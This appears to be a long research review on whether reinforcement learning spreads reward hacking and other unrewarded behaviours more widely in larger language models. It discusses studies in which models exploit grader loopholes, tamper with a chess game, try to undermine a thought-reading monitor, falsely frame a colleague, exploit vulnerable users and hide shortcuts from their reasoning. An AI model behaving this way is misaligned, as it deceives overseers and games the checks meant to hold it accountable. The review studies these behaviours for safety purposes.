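Most comparisons of emergent misalignment across model sizes use supervised fine-tuning, which trains every model on the same flawed answers. In RL, a model learns from its own attempts, so a small and a large model may learn different things from the same training setup. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that under one reward design the rate of reward hacking fell from 42.6 per cent at 2 billion parameters to 18.3 per cent at 32 billion. Any wider misbehaviour would depend on how much reward hacking each model had learned and how far it generalised.

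### Reproducing Anthropic's result with open models

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model which learned to reward hack in Anthropic's own coding environments also behaved badly on unrelated tests. Outsiders had no access to the model's weights or training details, so Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used Olmo 3 at 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS at 20 and 120 billion.

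The training problems came from programming contests, without the easy ones. The researchers gave the graders three loopholes, each of which let a program pass the tests without solving the problem. The models learned about the loopholes in one of three ways:

- *Hints.* The prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them.
- *Documents.* Before RL, the researchers trained the model on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts that described the loopholes. The prompt did not mention them.
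- *Both.* The model read the documents and also saw the hints. The researchers ran this version by accident, through a configuration mistake.

As a control, they ran the same RL with the loopholes closed.

They measured side effects with four of Anthropic's six tests. One consists of the open-ended questions that Betley and colleagues used, and another consists of questions about oversight, autonomy and deception. In the monitor test, the model plays an AI employee who learns that its company is about to install a monitor that can read its thoughts, and a judge checks whether it tries to undermine the monitor. In the framing test, the model plays a trading assistant that could gain a larger role by falsely accusing a colleague of a compliance violation.

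Golechha and colleagues also replaced the original judges, which had marked some garbled or confused answers as misaligned. Small models give more of these answers, so the original judges could have made them look more misaligned than large models. The new judge, Claude Opus 4.6, counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed clear malice, deception or pursuit of power.

### Olmo 3 at 7 and 32 billion parameters

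The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers in the runs for which Golechha and colleagues reported a rate for each test. One run of Olmo 7B with hints used a KL penalty of 0.02. The other runs used no penalty, except possibly those in the accidental setting, for which the researchers do not report the value.

| Setting | Model and seed | Open-ended | Oversight | Monitor | Framing | Published average | Average without framing |
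|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hints | Olmo 7B | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Hints | Olmo 7B, with KL penalty | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 18.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Hints | Olmo 32B | 1.2 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 27.0 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| Hints | GPT-OSS-20B | 1.3 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 6.8 |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, first | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 | 12.8 | 4.0 |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, second | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 | 10.0 | 7.0 |
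| Documents | Olmo 32B, first | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, second | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| Both | Olmo 7B, first | 3.3 | 11.5 | 2.0 | 44.0 | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| Both | Olmo 7B, second | 4.4 | 10.5 | 3.0 | 71.0 | 14.8 | 6.0 |
| Both | Olmo 32B, first | 3.2 | 11.5 | 3.0 | 16.0 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| Both | GPT-OSS-20B, second | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 4.7 |

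The published averages are the sum of the four rates divided by six, apparently because the two tests the researchers dropped still count as zero. This makes them a third lower than the true average of the four tests but doesn't change the order of the runs. The last column is an ordinary average of three tests.

With hints and no KL penalty, the larger Olmo model was more misaligned, at 6.4 per cent against 4.0 for the smaller one. This is weak evidence for an effect of size, because the comparison uses one run of each model and Golechha and colleagues listed only the runs with the most serious misalignment for this setting. With documents, two runs of the 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in their seed scored 2.8 points apart, more than the 2.4 points between the two sizes. The wording of the hints also mattered. In a separate set of runs on the 32-billion-parameter model, again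 with no KL penalty, the score was 8.6 per cent with one wording and 4.9 with another.

The order reversed when the models had learned about the loopholes from documents. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 10.0 and 12.8 per cent, and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 5.7 and 6.3. The smaller model also scored higher in the accidental setting. These results suggest that size matters, but they are far from conclusive. If size made no difference and all these runs were independent, every run of the smaller model would still score higher than every run of the larger one in both settings about once in 18 tries.

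Nearly all of this difference comes from the framing test. On the other three tests, the two sizes averaged 5.5 and 5.3 per cent after training with documents, and 5.8 and 5.9 per cent in the accidental setting. The smaller model framed a colleague much more often, but it did not misbehave on more kinds of test.

After training with documents, the 32-billion-parameter model was significantly more misaligned than its control. The smaller model scored higher in its first run, but the evidence was less clear because its control, trained with RL without loopholes, had also moved slightly towards misalignment. Some of the smaller model's bad behaviour therefore did not come from learning to cheat.

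In both families, some of the larger model's change came before RL. Training on the documents alone significantly raised the misalignment of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B, but not of Olmo 7B or GPT-OSS-20B. This broader side effect of supervised training on text about cheating fits the idea that larger models connect a text with more of its implications.

A follow-up experiment shows that chance could easily produce such a pattern. *Research note on negated reward hacking* (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on similar documents and measured misalignment before any RL. The original model scored 2.3 per cent. After training, it scored 6.2 per cent with one seed and 14.2 per cent with another. These scores are not directly comparable with those of Golechha and colleagues, because the note used all six tests and a different judge. But changing the seed alone moved the score by 8 points, which is more than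 the gap between the average scores of the two Olmo models with documents.

Golechha and colleagues also fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, which raised its misalignment score by about 4 points. In this model, learning to cheat through RL therefore had about as large a side effect as the standard supervised method. A low score on these tests may be due more to the model than to RL.

### GPT-OSS at 20 and 120 billion parameters

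In the GPT-OSS pair, the larger model was less affected, but it also did not learn to cheat as reliably. With hints, the 20-billion-parameter model scored 4.1 per cent, mostly from the monitor test, while the 120-billion-parameter model hardly differed from its control. With documents alone, neither model learned to use the loopholes, so those runs could not show whether cheating spreads to other behaviour.

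Both models learned to cheat in the accidental setting. Misalignment then rose significantly in the smaller model and fell significantly in the larger one. Golechha and colleagues call the fall surprising and do not explain it. The documents had raised the larger model's misalignment score before RL began, so RL may have partly reversed that increase. This would still be a side effect of RL, but it would not be evidence that learning to cheat makes a large model better behaved.

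The two models are also closer in size than their names suggest. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they have 116.8 and 20.9 billion parameters in total, but use only 5.1 and 3.6 billion for each token. The larger model therefore has 5.6 times as many parameters to store what it learns, but uses only 1.4 times as many for each token. A difference between the two could come from the number of experts as much as from the kind of size difference found among the Olmo models.

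Golechha and colleagues leave open whether size matters. They note that the larger Olmo model scored higher with hints, and that they had trouble getting GPT-OSS-120B to cheat consistently. They suspect that still larger models, perhaps with more than 500 billion parameters, might become misaligned more consistently. A larger model might have stronger moral concepts, which would make it easier to corrupt because it would be more likely to infer from its own cheating that it is a bad character.

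### Reward hacking without wider misalignment

Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) did not confirm the suspicion in a model above that size. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, they trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model from Moonshot AI. NVIDIA (2026) lists Kimi K2.5 at 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token.

Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi on a varied collection of coding environments with many kinds of loophole, ordered to encourage exploration. Some loopholes required the model to study the particular problem, so it could not simply memorize one trick. Both models found ways to cheat without being given documents or hints. GPT-OSS-120B often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat, but Kimi never wrote this.

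The cheating carried over to some environments not included in training. The trained models cheated more often than the originals on ImpossibleBench, which measures how readily a model exploits test cases, and in a chess environment where a model can win by tampering with the game. In a task that tested whether a model would take more computing power than it was allowed, GPT-OSS-120B found exploits the researchers had not expected.

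Elsewhere, the models missed easy exploits. In a maze task, a model could have found one by searching its files for the code that calculated its score. The models rarely searched, but when they did, they used what they found. They tended to try the first exploit they came up with and then stop. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that RL taught a set of techniques and a mild preference for using them, rather than a general drive to maximize reward.

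The models showed almost no wider misalignment. They gave ordinary answers to the open-ended questions and scored near zero on Anthropic's six tests. Kimi sometimes failed the monitor test after training, but it had before training too. An automated audit comparing the original and trained GPT-OSS-120B found no significant differences. Both models did become misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad example answers, as Betley and colleagues had done, so they were capable of emergent misalignment even though this kind of RL did not produce it.

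Kimi has a trillion parameters, but its result is limited evidence about model size because the model may have learned too little cheating for the effects to spread. Yudelson and Ivanov had trouble finding good training settings for it, it was less likely to cheat from the start, and in one set of environments it never found a loophole.

### Why the cheating did not spread

Yudelson and Ivanov consider several explanations. The simplest is that these two models resist emergent misalignment. They doubt this because supervised fine-tuning misaligned both models and Golechha and colleagues saw some misalignment in GPT-OSS. But Golechha and colleagues saw that misalignment in the 20-billion-parameter model and hardly at all in the 120-billion-parameter one, which Yudelson and Ivanov used. A model could also resist misalignment from RL but not from supervised fine-tuning, since RL tends to keep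 a model closer to its original behaviour.

Another explanation is the variety of the loopholes. Using the same trick thousands of times might lead a model to see itself as a cheat, while a model that needs many tricks might just learn the tricks. Golechha and colleagues had predicted the reverse, because they thought their models could memorize three loopholes but would need a general habit of seeking reward to handle a more varied set, and that this habit would spread further. The result with more varied loopholes counts against that prediction, but it does not establish the opposite, since Anthropic's environments were probably more varied still and its model became clearly misaligned.

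Almost all the environments also involved software, so the models may have learned to cheat only on software tasks. They did cheat more often on those tasks than on others. But cheating also increased on the non-software tasks in one of the tests, and in earlier experiments, training on code alone had produced broad misalignment.

It is harder to rule out that the RL was too short or poorly tuned. GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat robustly, which suggests that its training was strong enough to teach the narrow task, but longer training could still have had wider effects.

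The last explanation is that a model needs to have learned about reward hacking before it learns to do it. Documents about cheating might link it with deceit and other bad behaviour, so that strengthening reward hacking also strengthens the rest. The results fit this explanation, since misalignment was strong in Anthropic's experiment, inconsistent in the one by Golechha and colleagues, and nearly absent without documents. However, documents are not necessary, because both earlier experiments also found misalignment with hints alone, and OpenAI's o3-mini became misaligned after RL that rewarded wrong answers.

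Hints that tell the model it is about to do something forbidden might have the same effect as documents. Yudelson and Ivanov tested something similar by telling GPT-OSS-120B during RL that cheating was evil and that it must never cheat. The model briefly cheated less, then returned to its old rate, and its scores on the misalignment tests did not change. They added the instruction only after the model had learned to cheat, and kept it for about 50 steps. By then the model had probably learned to ignore such text, since its reasoning never mentioned it. Giving the instruction from the first step would be a better test.

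None of these explanations depends directly on size, but several involve factors that change with size, such as how well a model understands that it is cheating. Null results may also be underreported. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post reported knowing of several failed, unpublished attempts to produce emergent misalignment through RL. If the commenter is right, the published experiments give too high an estimate of how often learning to cheat leads to broader misalignment.

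### A beneficial lesson that spread widely

RL can have broad side effects when the grader rewards a general trait. For *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Akshay Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI wrote conversations that test fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. They replaced 5 per cent of a standard RL mixture with these conversations and rewarded answers that showed the traits. The comparison model started from the same point and received the same amount of training, but only on the standard mixture.

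The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 benchmarks, and it did significantly worse on 3. The benchmarks included tests of deception, reward hacking and compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models.

The researchers then restricted the added conversations to health. The model trained on these conversations did better on 17 of 19 benchmarks unrelated to health, and 14 of the improvements were significant. Its score for avoiding reward hacking on a set of impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score for avoiding deception in its reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. Its score on a general test of misalignment improved from 0.840 to 0.877, but this could have been due to chance.

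To find out whether the conversations or the rewards were responsible, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the original conversations, which covered all subjects, but rewarded it only for being generally helpful and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative benchmarks. The model rewarded for the traits improved on seven of them, so the broader improvement depended on rewarding the traits.

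Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. The model trained on the traits refused 23.9 per cent of the time on the alignment benchmarks, compared with 13.2 per cent for the comparison model, and 2.7 per cent of the time in everyday conversations, compared with 1.5. But on prompts that both models answered, it still did better on 19 of 20 benchmarks. It also did better on 14 of 16 benchmarks built from real user traffic, which should look less like tests, though the average gain there was only 3.6 points.

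The health experiment covered only one subject, but it taught honesty and caution, which also matter in programming and most other work. A model that becomes more honest about medicine may well become more honest about code. The graders in the reward-hacking experiments rewarded programs that passed tests, which a model can achieve with tricks that have no use outside programming. This difference could explain why the health training affected behavior in other areas and the reward-hacking training mostly did not, even if the models had been the same size.

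Earlier training also affected how broadly later fine-tuning changed a model's behavior. When Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned the model trained on beneficial traits to give bad medical advice, its score on the general misalignment test fell by 0.08, while the score of a version that had received no RL fell by 0.36. Both models became worse at medicine, so the RL mostly limited the breadth of the damage. The second model had not received the standard RL either, so the experiment does not show that the training on beneficial traits protected the first.

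The study shows that RL on a single subject can have effects far beyond it, but it cannot show whether those effects broaden with model size. All the trained models started from the same initial model, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed. Scores on the traits rose from o3 to GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but those models differ in age and training as well as possibly in size.

### Size, starting point and environment

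In the reward-hacking results, misalignment fell as total model size rose, but the amount of earlier training could explain the whole trend. Olmo 7B was the most misaligned after training with documents, Olmo 32B was less so, GPT-OSS-120B was hardly affected and Kimi K2.5 showed almost no misalignment. In the runs with documents, the Olmo models started as base models and had only a short course of instruction training before RL, whereas OpenAI and Moonshot AI had already put GPT-OSS and Kimi through their full training as assistants, including RL.

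The starting model can change the direction of a side effect. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a Qwen3 model and a Gemma-3 model with RL on the same mathematics data. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. If models from different families also differ in size, a reader could mistake a difference like this for an effect of size.

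Recognizing tests could also distort comparisons between models of different sizes. When Golechha and colleagues told a misaligned Olmo 32B model that it was being evaluated, its misalignment fell more than when they told it to act ethically. They are not confident in this result, which comes from small samples. But if larger models recognize tests more often without being told, their low misalignment scores will partly reflect good behaviour under observation.

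The RL comparison with the most model sizes measured exploitation in the training environments, not whether it spread beyond them. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using three seeds in each of three environments. An AI judge played the users and rewarded answers that would please them. Half the users were vulnerable to manipulation or wanted to hear that a bad idea was good. The researchers scored how much each model exploited these users, compared with how it treated the others.

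| Environment | How the model could identify a vulnerable user | Rank correlation with size | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life coaching | The prompt described the user's character | −0.84 | −0.63 |
| Advice about a harmful habit | From the style of the message | +0.81 | +0.90 |
| Political questions | From the style of the message | +0.72 | +0.76 |

In life coaching, the larger models earned high rewards with safer answers. In the other two environments, they exploited vulnerable users more than the smaller models did. Eshuijs and colleagues changed features of the environments one at a time and traced the reversal to the role the prompt gave the model and how openly the prompt identified the vulnerable users.

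Part of the pattern comes from the measure, which is the difference between a model's harm scores with vulnerable users and with other users. Suppose that, on a harm scale from 1 to 10, a small model scores 6 with everyone, while a large model scores 6 with vulnerable users and 2 with the others. The small model's gap is 0 and the large model's is 4, although the large model does less harm overall. A positive correlation between model size and this gap can therefore mean that larger models are better at telling users apart, not that they are more harmful in general. That ability is still worrying in a model that has learned to exploit people.

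Size had opposite effects in different environments, even with the same training and repeated seeds. The effect of size on how broadly models generalize what they learn is probably no simpler than its effect on what they learn. In the Olmo pair, which comes closest to isolating size, the direction of the effect depended on how the models learned about the loopholes, and the difference after training with documents came almost entirely from one test.

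These experiments give little reason to expect RL on narrow tasks to become safer or more dangerous with size alone. They are also only weak evidence that size has no effect, because the largest models often learned the least. A much better test at a trillion parameters would be to train Kimi K2.5 until it cheats as often as GPT-OSS-120B in the same environments, with several seeds and a control without loopholes.

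## Hitchhiking in reinforcement learning of very large models

In the reward-hacking experiments, the rewarded behaviour was itself bad, and the researchers looked for other bad behaviour alongside it. Hitchhiking could also happen when the rewarded behaviour is good, for example if rewarding correct Python code made a model flatter users more. Whether this risk grows with model size depends on how RL changes behaviours that don't affect the reward.

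### A behaviour with its own parameters

Suppose a model makes two independent choices in every answer to a programming task. It checks for special cases half the time (behaviour a) and flatters the user 10 per cent of the time (behaviour b). The grader gives a reward of 1 for checking and 0 for not checking, and flattery does not affect the reward.

Suppose also that each choice depends on a single parameter of its own, the log-odds of the behaviour. For a behaviour of probability p, this is z = ln(p/(1 − p)). Let b equal 1 in answers that flatter and 0 in the rest, and let q be the probability of flattery. The gradient of an answer's log-probability with respect to z_b is then b − q. RL weights this gradient by the answer's advantage, its reward r minus the average reward r̄, so the expected update to z_b is

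$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\bar r)(b-q)\big]=\operatorname{Cov}(r,b)=0$$

The covariance is zero because the reward depends only on a, and a is independent of b. The four kinds of answer cancel exactly:

| Answer | Share of answers | Advantage | b − q | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and flatters | 5% | +0.5 | +0.9 | +0.0225 |
| Checks only | 45% | +0.5 | −0.1 | −0.0225 |
| Flatters only | 5% | −0.5 | +0.9 | −0.0225 |
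| Neither | 45% | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.0225 |

The same sum for checking comes to 0.25, so checking becomes more common while flattery on average stays where it was.

A real run uses a sample of answers, in which the cancellation is imperfect. If the model writes eight answers, four of which check and one of which flatters, the update to z_b is +0.0625 when the flattering answer is one of the four that check and −0.0625 when it isn't. Both are equally likely, so flattery drifts at random. With n answers per step and a learning rate η, the typical size of one step is

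$$\eta\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}{n}}$$

At a learning rate of 0.1 and 512 answers per step, this is about 0.0007. The typical sum of random steps grows with the square root of their number, so after 1,000 steps the log-odds would typically move by 0.02, taking flattery from 10 per cent to 10.2 or 9.8 per cent. This is an overestimate, because the advantages shrink towards zero once nearly every answer checks for special cases. Sampling noise is therefore a poor explanation for a large change in an unrewarded behaviour, particularly if the change recurs with different random seeds.

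### The same behaviour with shared parameters

Now let both choices depend on the same list of parameters, w. The log-odds of checking are the inner product ⟨w, φ_a⟩ and those of flattery are ⟨w, φ_b⟩, where φ_a and φ_b are directions of length 1. The expected update becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\bar r)\big((a-p)\,\varphi_a+(b-q)\,\varphi_b\big)\big]=p(1-p)\,\varphi_a$$

where p is now the probability of checking. The term for flattery still vanishes, because flattery still earns nothing. But the parameters move along φ_a, and this changes the log-odds of flattery whenever the two directions overlap:

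$$\Delta z_b=\langle\varphi_a,\varphi_b\rangle\,\Delta z_a$$

With an overlap of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.1, one step adds 0.025 to the log-odds of checking and 0.005 to those of flattery. A whole run that takes checking from 50 to 99 per cent raises its log-odds, z_a, by 4.6. The table shows the effect on a behaviour that starts at 10 per cent and on one that starts at 1 in 100,000.

| Overlap | Change in log-odds of b | Starting at 10% | Starting at 1 in 100,000 |
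|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.92 | 4% | 0.4 in 100,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.05 | +0.23 | 12% | 1.3 in 100,000 |
| 0.2 | +0.92 | 22% | 2.5 in 100,000 |

A single lesson with a modest overlap can double the rate of a common habit, but a very rare habit stays very rare. A leading model learns many lessons during RL, so their combined effect matters more. If there are 100 lessons, each as large as the one above and with an overlap of magnitude 0.05, and the signs are random, the changes in log-odds typically add up to about 10 × 0.23 = 2.3, enough to multiply the odds of the rare behaviour by ten. If all the signs are positive, the total is 23 and the rare behaviour becomes almost certain. Real overlaps change during training, so a real run would not follow this arithmetic for long, but the example shows that whether the overlaps consistently share a sign matters much more than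 the size of any one overlap.

The reward can also discourage a hitchhiking behaviour. If flattery made the code slightly worse, flattering answers would receive less reward on average, and the covariance would be negative. Hitchhiking is therefore most plausible for behaviours that do not affect the reward, and for those that never appear on the training prompts, where the grader cannot penalise them.

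### What a KL penalty preserves

A penalty for drifting away from the starting model gives unrewarded behaviour something to return to. With a penalty of strength λ, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

where π₀ is the starting model. Two answers with the same reward get the same multiplier, so their odds relative to each other do not change. If 30 per cent of the starting model's answers solved the task and one in ten of those flattered the user, then RL might raise the share of solutions to 99 per cent, but one in ten of them would still flatter. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li and colleagues use this known result as a baseline for their multiplication experiments. At the optimum, RL acts as a filter that removes wrong answers without changing the mixture of accepted ones.

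So hitchhiking happens on the training prompts only because training stops before the optimum, or because developers use a weak penalty or none. Other prompts have less protection, since a penalty calculated on Python exercises, for example, does not directly limit changes in how the model responds to requests for personal advice.

### A wrong answer that many prompts accept

The experiments in *Wrong the Same Way* are the clearest evidence that training on one prompt changes the answers to others through shared parameters. The wrong answer's share rose from 0.025 when it was accepted on only one problem to 0.160 when it was accepted on all 64. This trend was almost absent with separate parameters.

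The mechanism pushes in both directions. Let V be the *pass rate*, the share of answers that earn a reward of 1. On a problem that accepts the wrong answer, its advantage is 1 − V, and on a problem that rejects it, its advantage is −V. If a fraction u of the problems accept it, the model gives it equally often on all of them, and every pair of problems has the same gradient overlap, then the combined push from the other problems is proportional to

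$$u(1-V)-(1-u)V=u-V$$

Suppose the pass rate is 0.6. A wrong answer accepted on 25 per cent of problems gets a push of −0.35, and one accepted on 90 per cent gets +0.30. As the model improves and the pass rate reaches 0.95, the push on the second answer falls to −0.05. RL can therefore spread a wrong answer early in training and suppress it later. The formula leaves out other influences that Li and colleagues found to be about as large, so it indicates the direction of the push but doesn't predict the outcome.

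The comparison with separate parameters originally used a simple table of probabilities, which differs from a transformer in other ways besides not sharing parameters between problems. The researchers therefore also gave each problem its own copy of the same transformer. When all the problems used one transformer, the share of wrong answers rose by 0.021 with each doubling in the number of problems that accepted the same answer. With separate copies, it rose by only 0.002. This rules out the main alternative explanation, that the original result came from the other differences between the table and the transformer.

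The figure of 0.160 depends on the learning rate. Li and colleagues reported results for the smallest rate that earned nearly the best reward. At three times that rate, when the same wrong answer was accepted on every problem, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 0.60 from its starting value. Answers accepted on a single problem still became less common. Adding a strong KL penalty removed the drift for such answers, as expected from the filter result, but accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.821 because the penalty also preserved the starting model's mistakes.

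Fixing shared errors also helped more than fixing scattered ones. The researchers started from a model with both kinds of error and compared two repairs to the grader that removed the same number of wrongly accepted answers. Accuracy reached 0.987 after removing the error shared by all the problems, compared with 0.909 after removing the scattered errors. At the higher learning rate, the gap was 38 percentage points.

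These experiments did not vary model size. They all used one transformer design with 101,706 parameters, thousands of times smaller than even a small language model. The measure also includes only wrong answers that the grader accepts, so every answer it counts earned reward somewhere. The experiments show that the channel hitchhiking would need exists, but they don't show a completely unrewarded behaviour spreading through it.

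### The argument that frontier RL is riskier

The case for expecting more hitchhiking in very large models rests on four claims:

- Larger models apply a narrow lesson more widely.
- They do so after RL as well as after supervised fine-tuning.
- The wider effects include behaviours unrelated to anything that earned reward.
- Later training leaves those behaviours in place.

If all four claims are true, a developer that trains a very large model on thousands of narrow tasks should expect the model to build up unplanned habits, some of them harmful. Because the argument needs all four claims, it is weaker than any one of them. If each had a 60 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be only 13 per cent.

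The evidence that larger models generalize more widely is mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation with size that depended heavily on their largest models, while EMERGE showed no trend between 4 and 70 billion parameters. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports wider generalization in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini after both were fine-tuned to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm. Successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm rose from 28 to 78 per cent. But the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so the models did not have to generalize far.

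*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) shows that unexpected generalization doesn't require a very large model. The researchers used a model with only 1.7 billion parameters to design datasets with side effects that a reader would not expect from their content. Many of these side effects also appeared in other model families and at other sizes. This suggests that small models can reveal side effects that larger models share, but not that the effects grow stronger with size. Machine-learning researchers who tried to predict the side effects were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so people are evidently poor at judging whether training content and a behaviour are unrelated inside a model.

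### Evidence from reinforcement learning

RL experiments give less support to the idea that larger models generalize more widely. Among the open models trained to cheat, whether generalization increased or decreased with size depended on how the models learned about the loopholes, and the largest models showed almost no wider misalignment.

More recent work also finds small effects. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) began with models trained to follow a written character, then used RL to reward behaviour that went against that character. After RL that rewarded complying with certain harmful requests, every model took harmful actions more often in a test of autonomous work. The increase was slight after RL that rewarded cheating on tasks. Severe emergent misalignment stayed near zero in both cases.

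A related worry is that RL teaches models to care about pleasing the grader, regardless of the task's purpose. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and OpenAI developed a test for this. They train copies of a model from different points in an RL run on invented documents that describe what the grader wants and what another authority, such as the user or the law, wants. They then measure whom the model tries to please. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, did not find the reported effect in Olmo 3, whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RL. One failed replication in a different model does not refute the original finding, but it suggests that RL does not produce the tendency in every model.

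### Behaviours unrelated to the reward

The argument is weakest where it moves from related behaviours to unrelated ones. Emergent misalignment is the best-known example of narrow training having broad effects, but its training data already express the bad trait, so in the derivation above φ_a and φ_b would share an obvious component, harm to the user.

A reward for correct Python code contains no such component. Evidence that training on harmful answers makes a model more broadly harmful is therefore little help in predicting whether training on correct answers makes it flatter users. Reward hacking is not a much better analogy, because the model earns reward for behaviour it may recognize as cheating. OpenAI's training on health conversations improved behaviour far outside health, but it rewarded honesty and caution directly.

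In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, RL on ordinary bug-fixing tasks raised the rate of lying on a separate honesty test, although the researchers had not deliberately put any loopholes into the tasks. This comes closer to hitchhiking, because the purpose of the training has nothing to do with lying. But the tasks could still have contained accidental loopholes, or the grader could have favoured confident claims that a repair had worked. In either case, the lying would have come from something the reward did favour. Telling these explanations apart would require examining which answers earned reward.

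Soubki and colleagues' method can do part of that accounting. They measure how much a training step changes each answer's probability, then calculate the covariance between that change and the amount of some trait in the answer. The result is the change in the trait's average level. Biologists call this relation the Price equation and use it to describe how natural selection changes the average trait in a population.

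In one experiment, researchers trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question had four options and came with a suggestion, such as "Another person suggested D", but the model earned reward only for the correct answer. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. When they were right 25 or 10 per cent of the time, they had almost no effect by the end of training. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25 per cent of the time gives no information, so that condition closely matches the independent case in the derivation.

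However, following a suggestion earned reward whenever the suggestion was right. The experiment shows RL strengthening a convenient shortcut, which would not require a connection between unrelated behaviours.

A second experiment followed 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model during 20 steps of RL on mathematics problems. At the start, five were more active in correct answers, five were more active in wrong ones, and five had almost no relation to correctness. The first group generally became more active and the second less active. The unrelated features stayed close to their starting levels, apart from some brief changes.

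That is mild evidence against strong hitchhiking, but the test covered only five unrelated features out of more than 32,000. Soubki and colleagues also left out any feature that was active in fewer than 10 per cent of samples, which excludes the rare behaviours that would be hardest to notice. And the calculation uses the actual change in each answer's probability, which combines the direct effect of reward with any effect of shared parameters, so its accuracy does not show how much each contributed.

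### An accidental penalty at Google

In a training error at Google, feedback had an effect that the developers did not want. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent at the beginning of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

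Language associated with shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. These measures cannot all be counts of the same shortcuts. If mentioned shortcuts had fallen by 61 per cent and unmentioned ones had come to make up 36.4 per cent of the total, the total would have nearly halved, not risen. The increase in the unmentioned share is therefore clearer than the change in the overall amount of cheating. In a comparable run that Google examined, the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall.

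The run was small and not part of any production model, so this case comes from a frontier developer but not from a frontier-sized training run. Google didn't compare model sizes, so the case can't show whether size mattered. It also can't show whether parameter sharing mattered, because the penalty acted directly on the reasoning, and a model with separate parameters for every prompt could have learned to hide its shortcuts in the same way.

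*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training could make a model's reasoning hide bad behaviour even when only the final outputs were graded. It describes two mechanisms. The model may generalize from writing safe-looking answers to writing safe-looking reasoning, which would be an effect of shared parameters. Or safe-looking reasoning may lead to safer answers, so that it accompanies the outputs that earn reward and becomes more common through covariance. Using separate parameters for reasoning and answers should weaken the first effect, but not the second.

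### Whether later training removes the behaviour

In the derivation, flattery does not fall after it has risen, even though it is unrewarded, because the advantages disappear when almost every answer earns full reward. Later training on other tasks would raise or lower it, depending on how those tasks overlap with it.

Results from Tülu 3, a family of open models with published checkpoints, are consistent with this. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked unintended habits from supervised fine-tuning through training on human preferences and then RL. The habits sometimes grew stronger and sometimes weaker, but in general they did not disappear. The researchers found no simple rule that predicted the changes.

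*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) found a more encouraging pattern when it tested OLMo 3 for *instrumental convergence*, the tendency to seek things that are useful for almost any goal, such as resources or avoiding shutdown. The tendency rose near the start of the later training stages, but the final model after RL showed less of it than the model had after supervised fine-tuning alone. The test had only 76 tasks, so small differences between checkpoints mean little. At steps 50, 75 and 100 of the RL run, the model showed the tendency on 29, 31 and 28 tasks, respectively.

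These findings concern training that did not target the behaviour. Deliberate correction can work quickly, as it did for emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. But developers can only correct behaviours they know about, and hitchhiking is a worry mainly because it could change behaviours that nobody thought to test.

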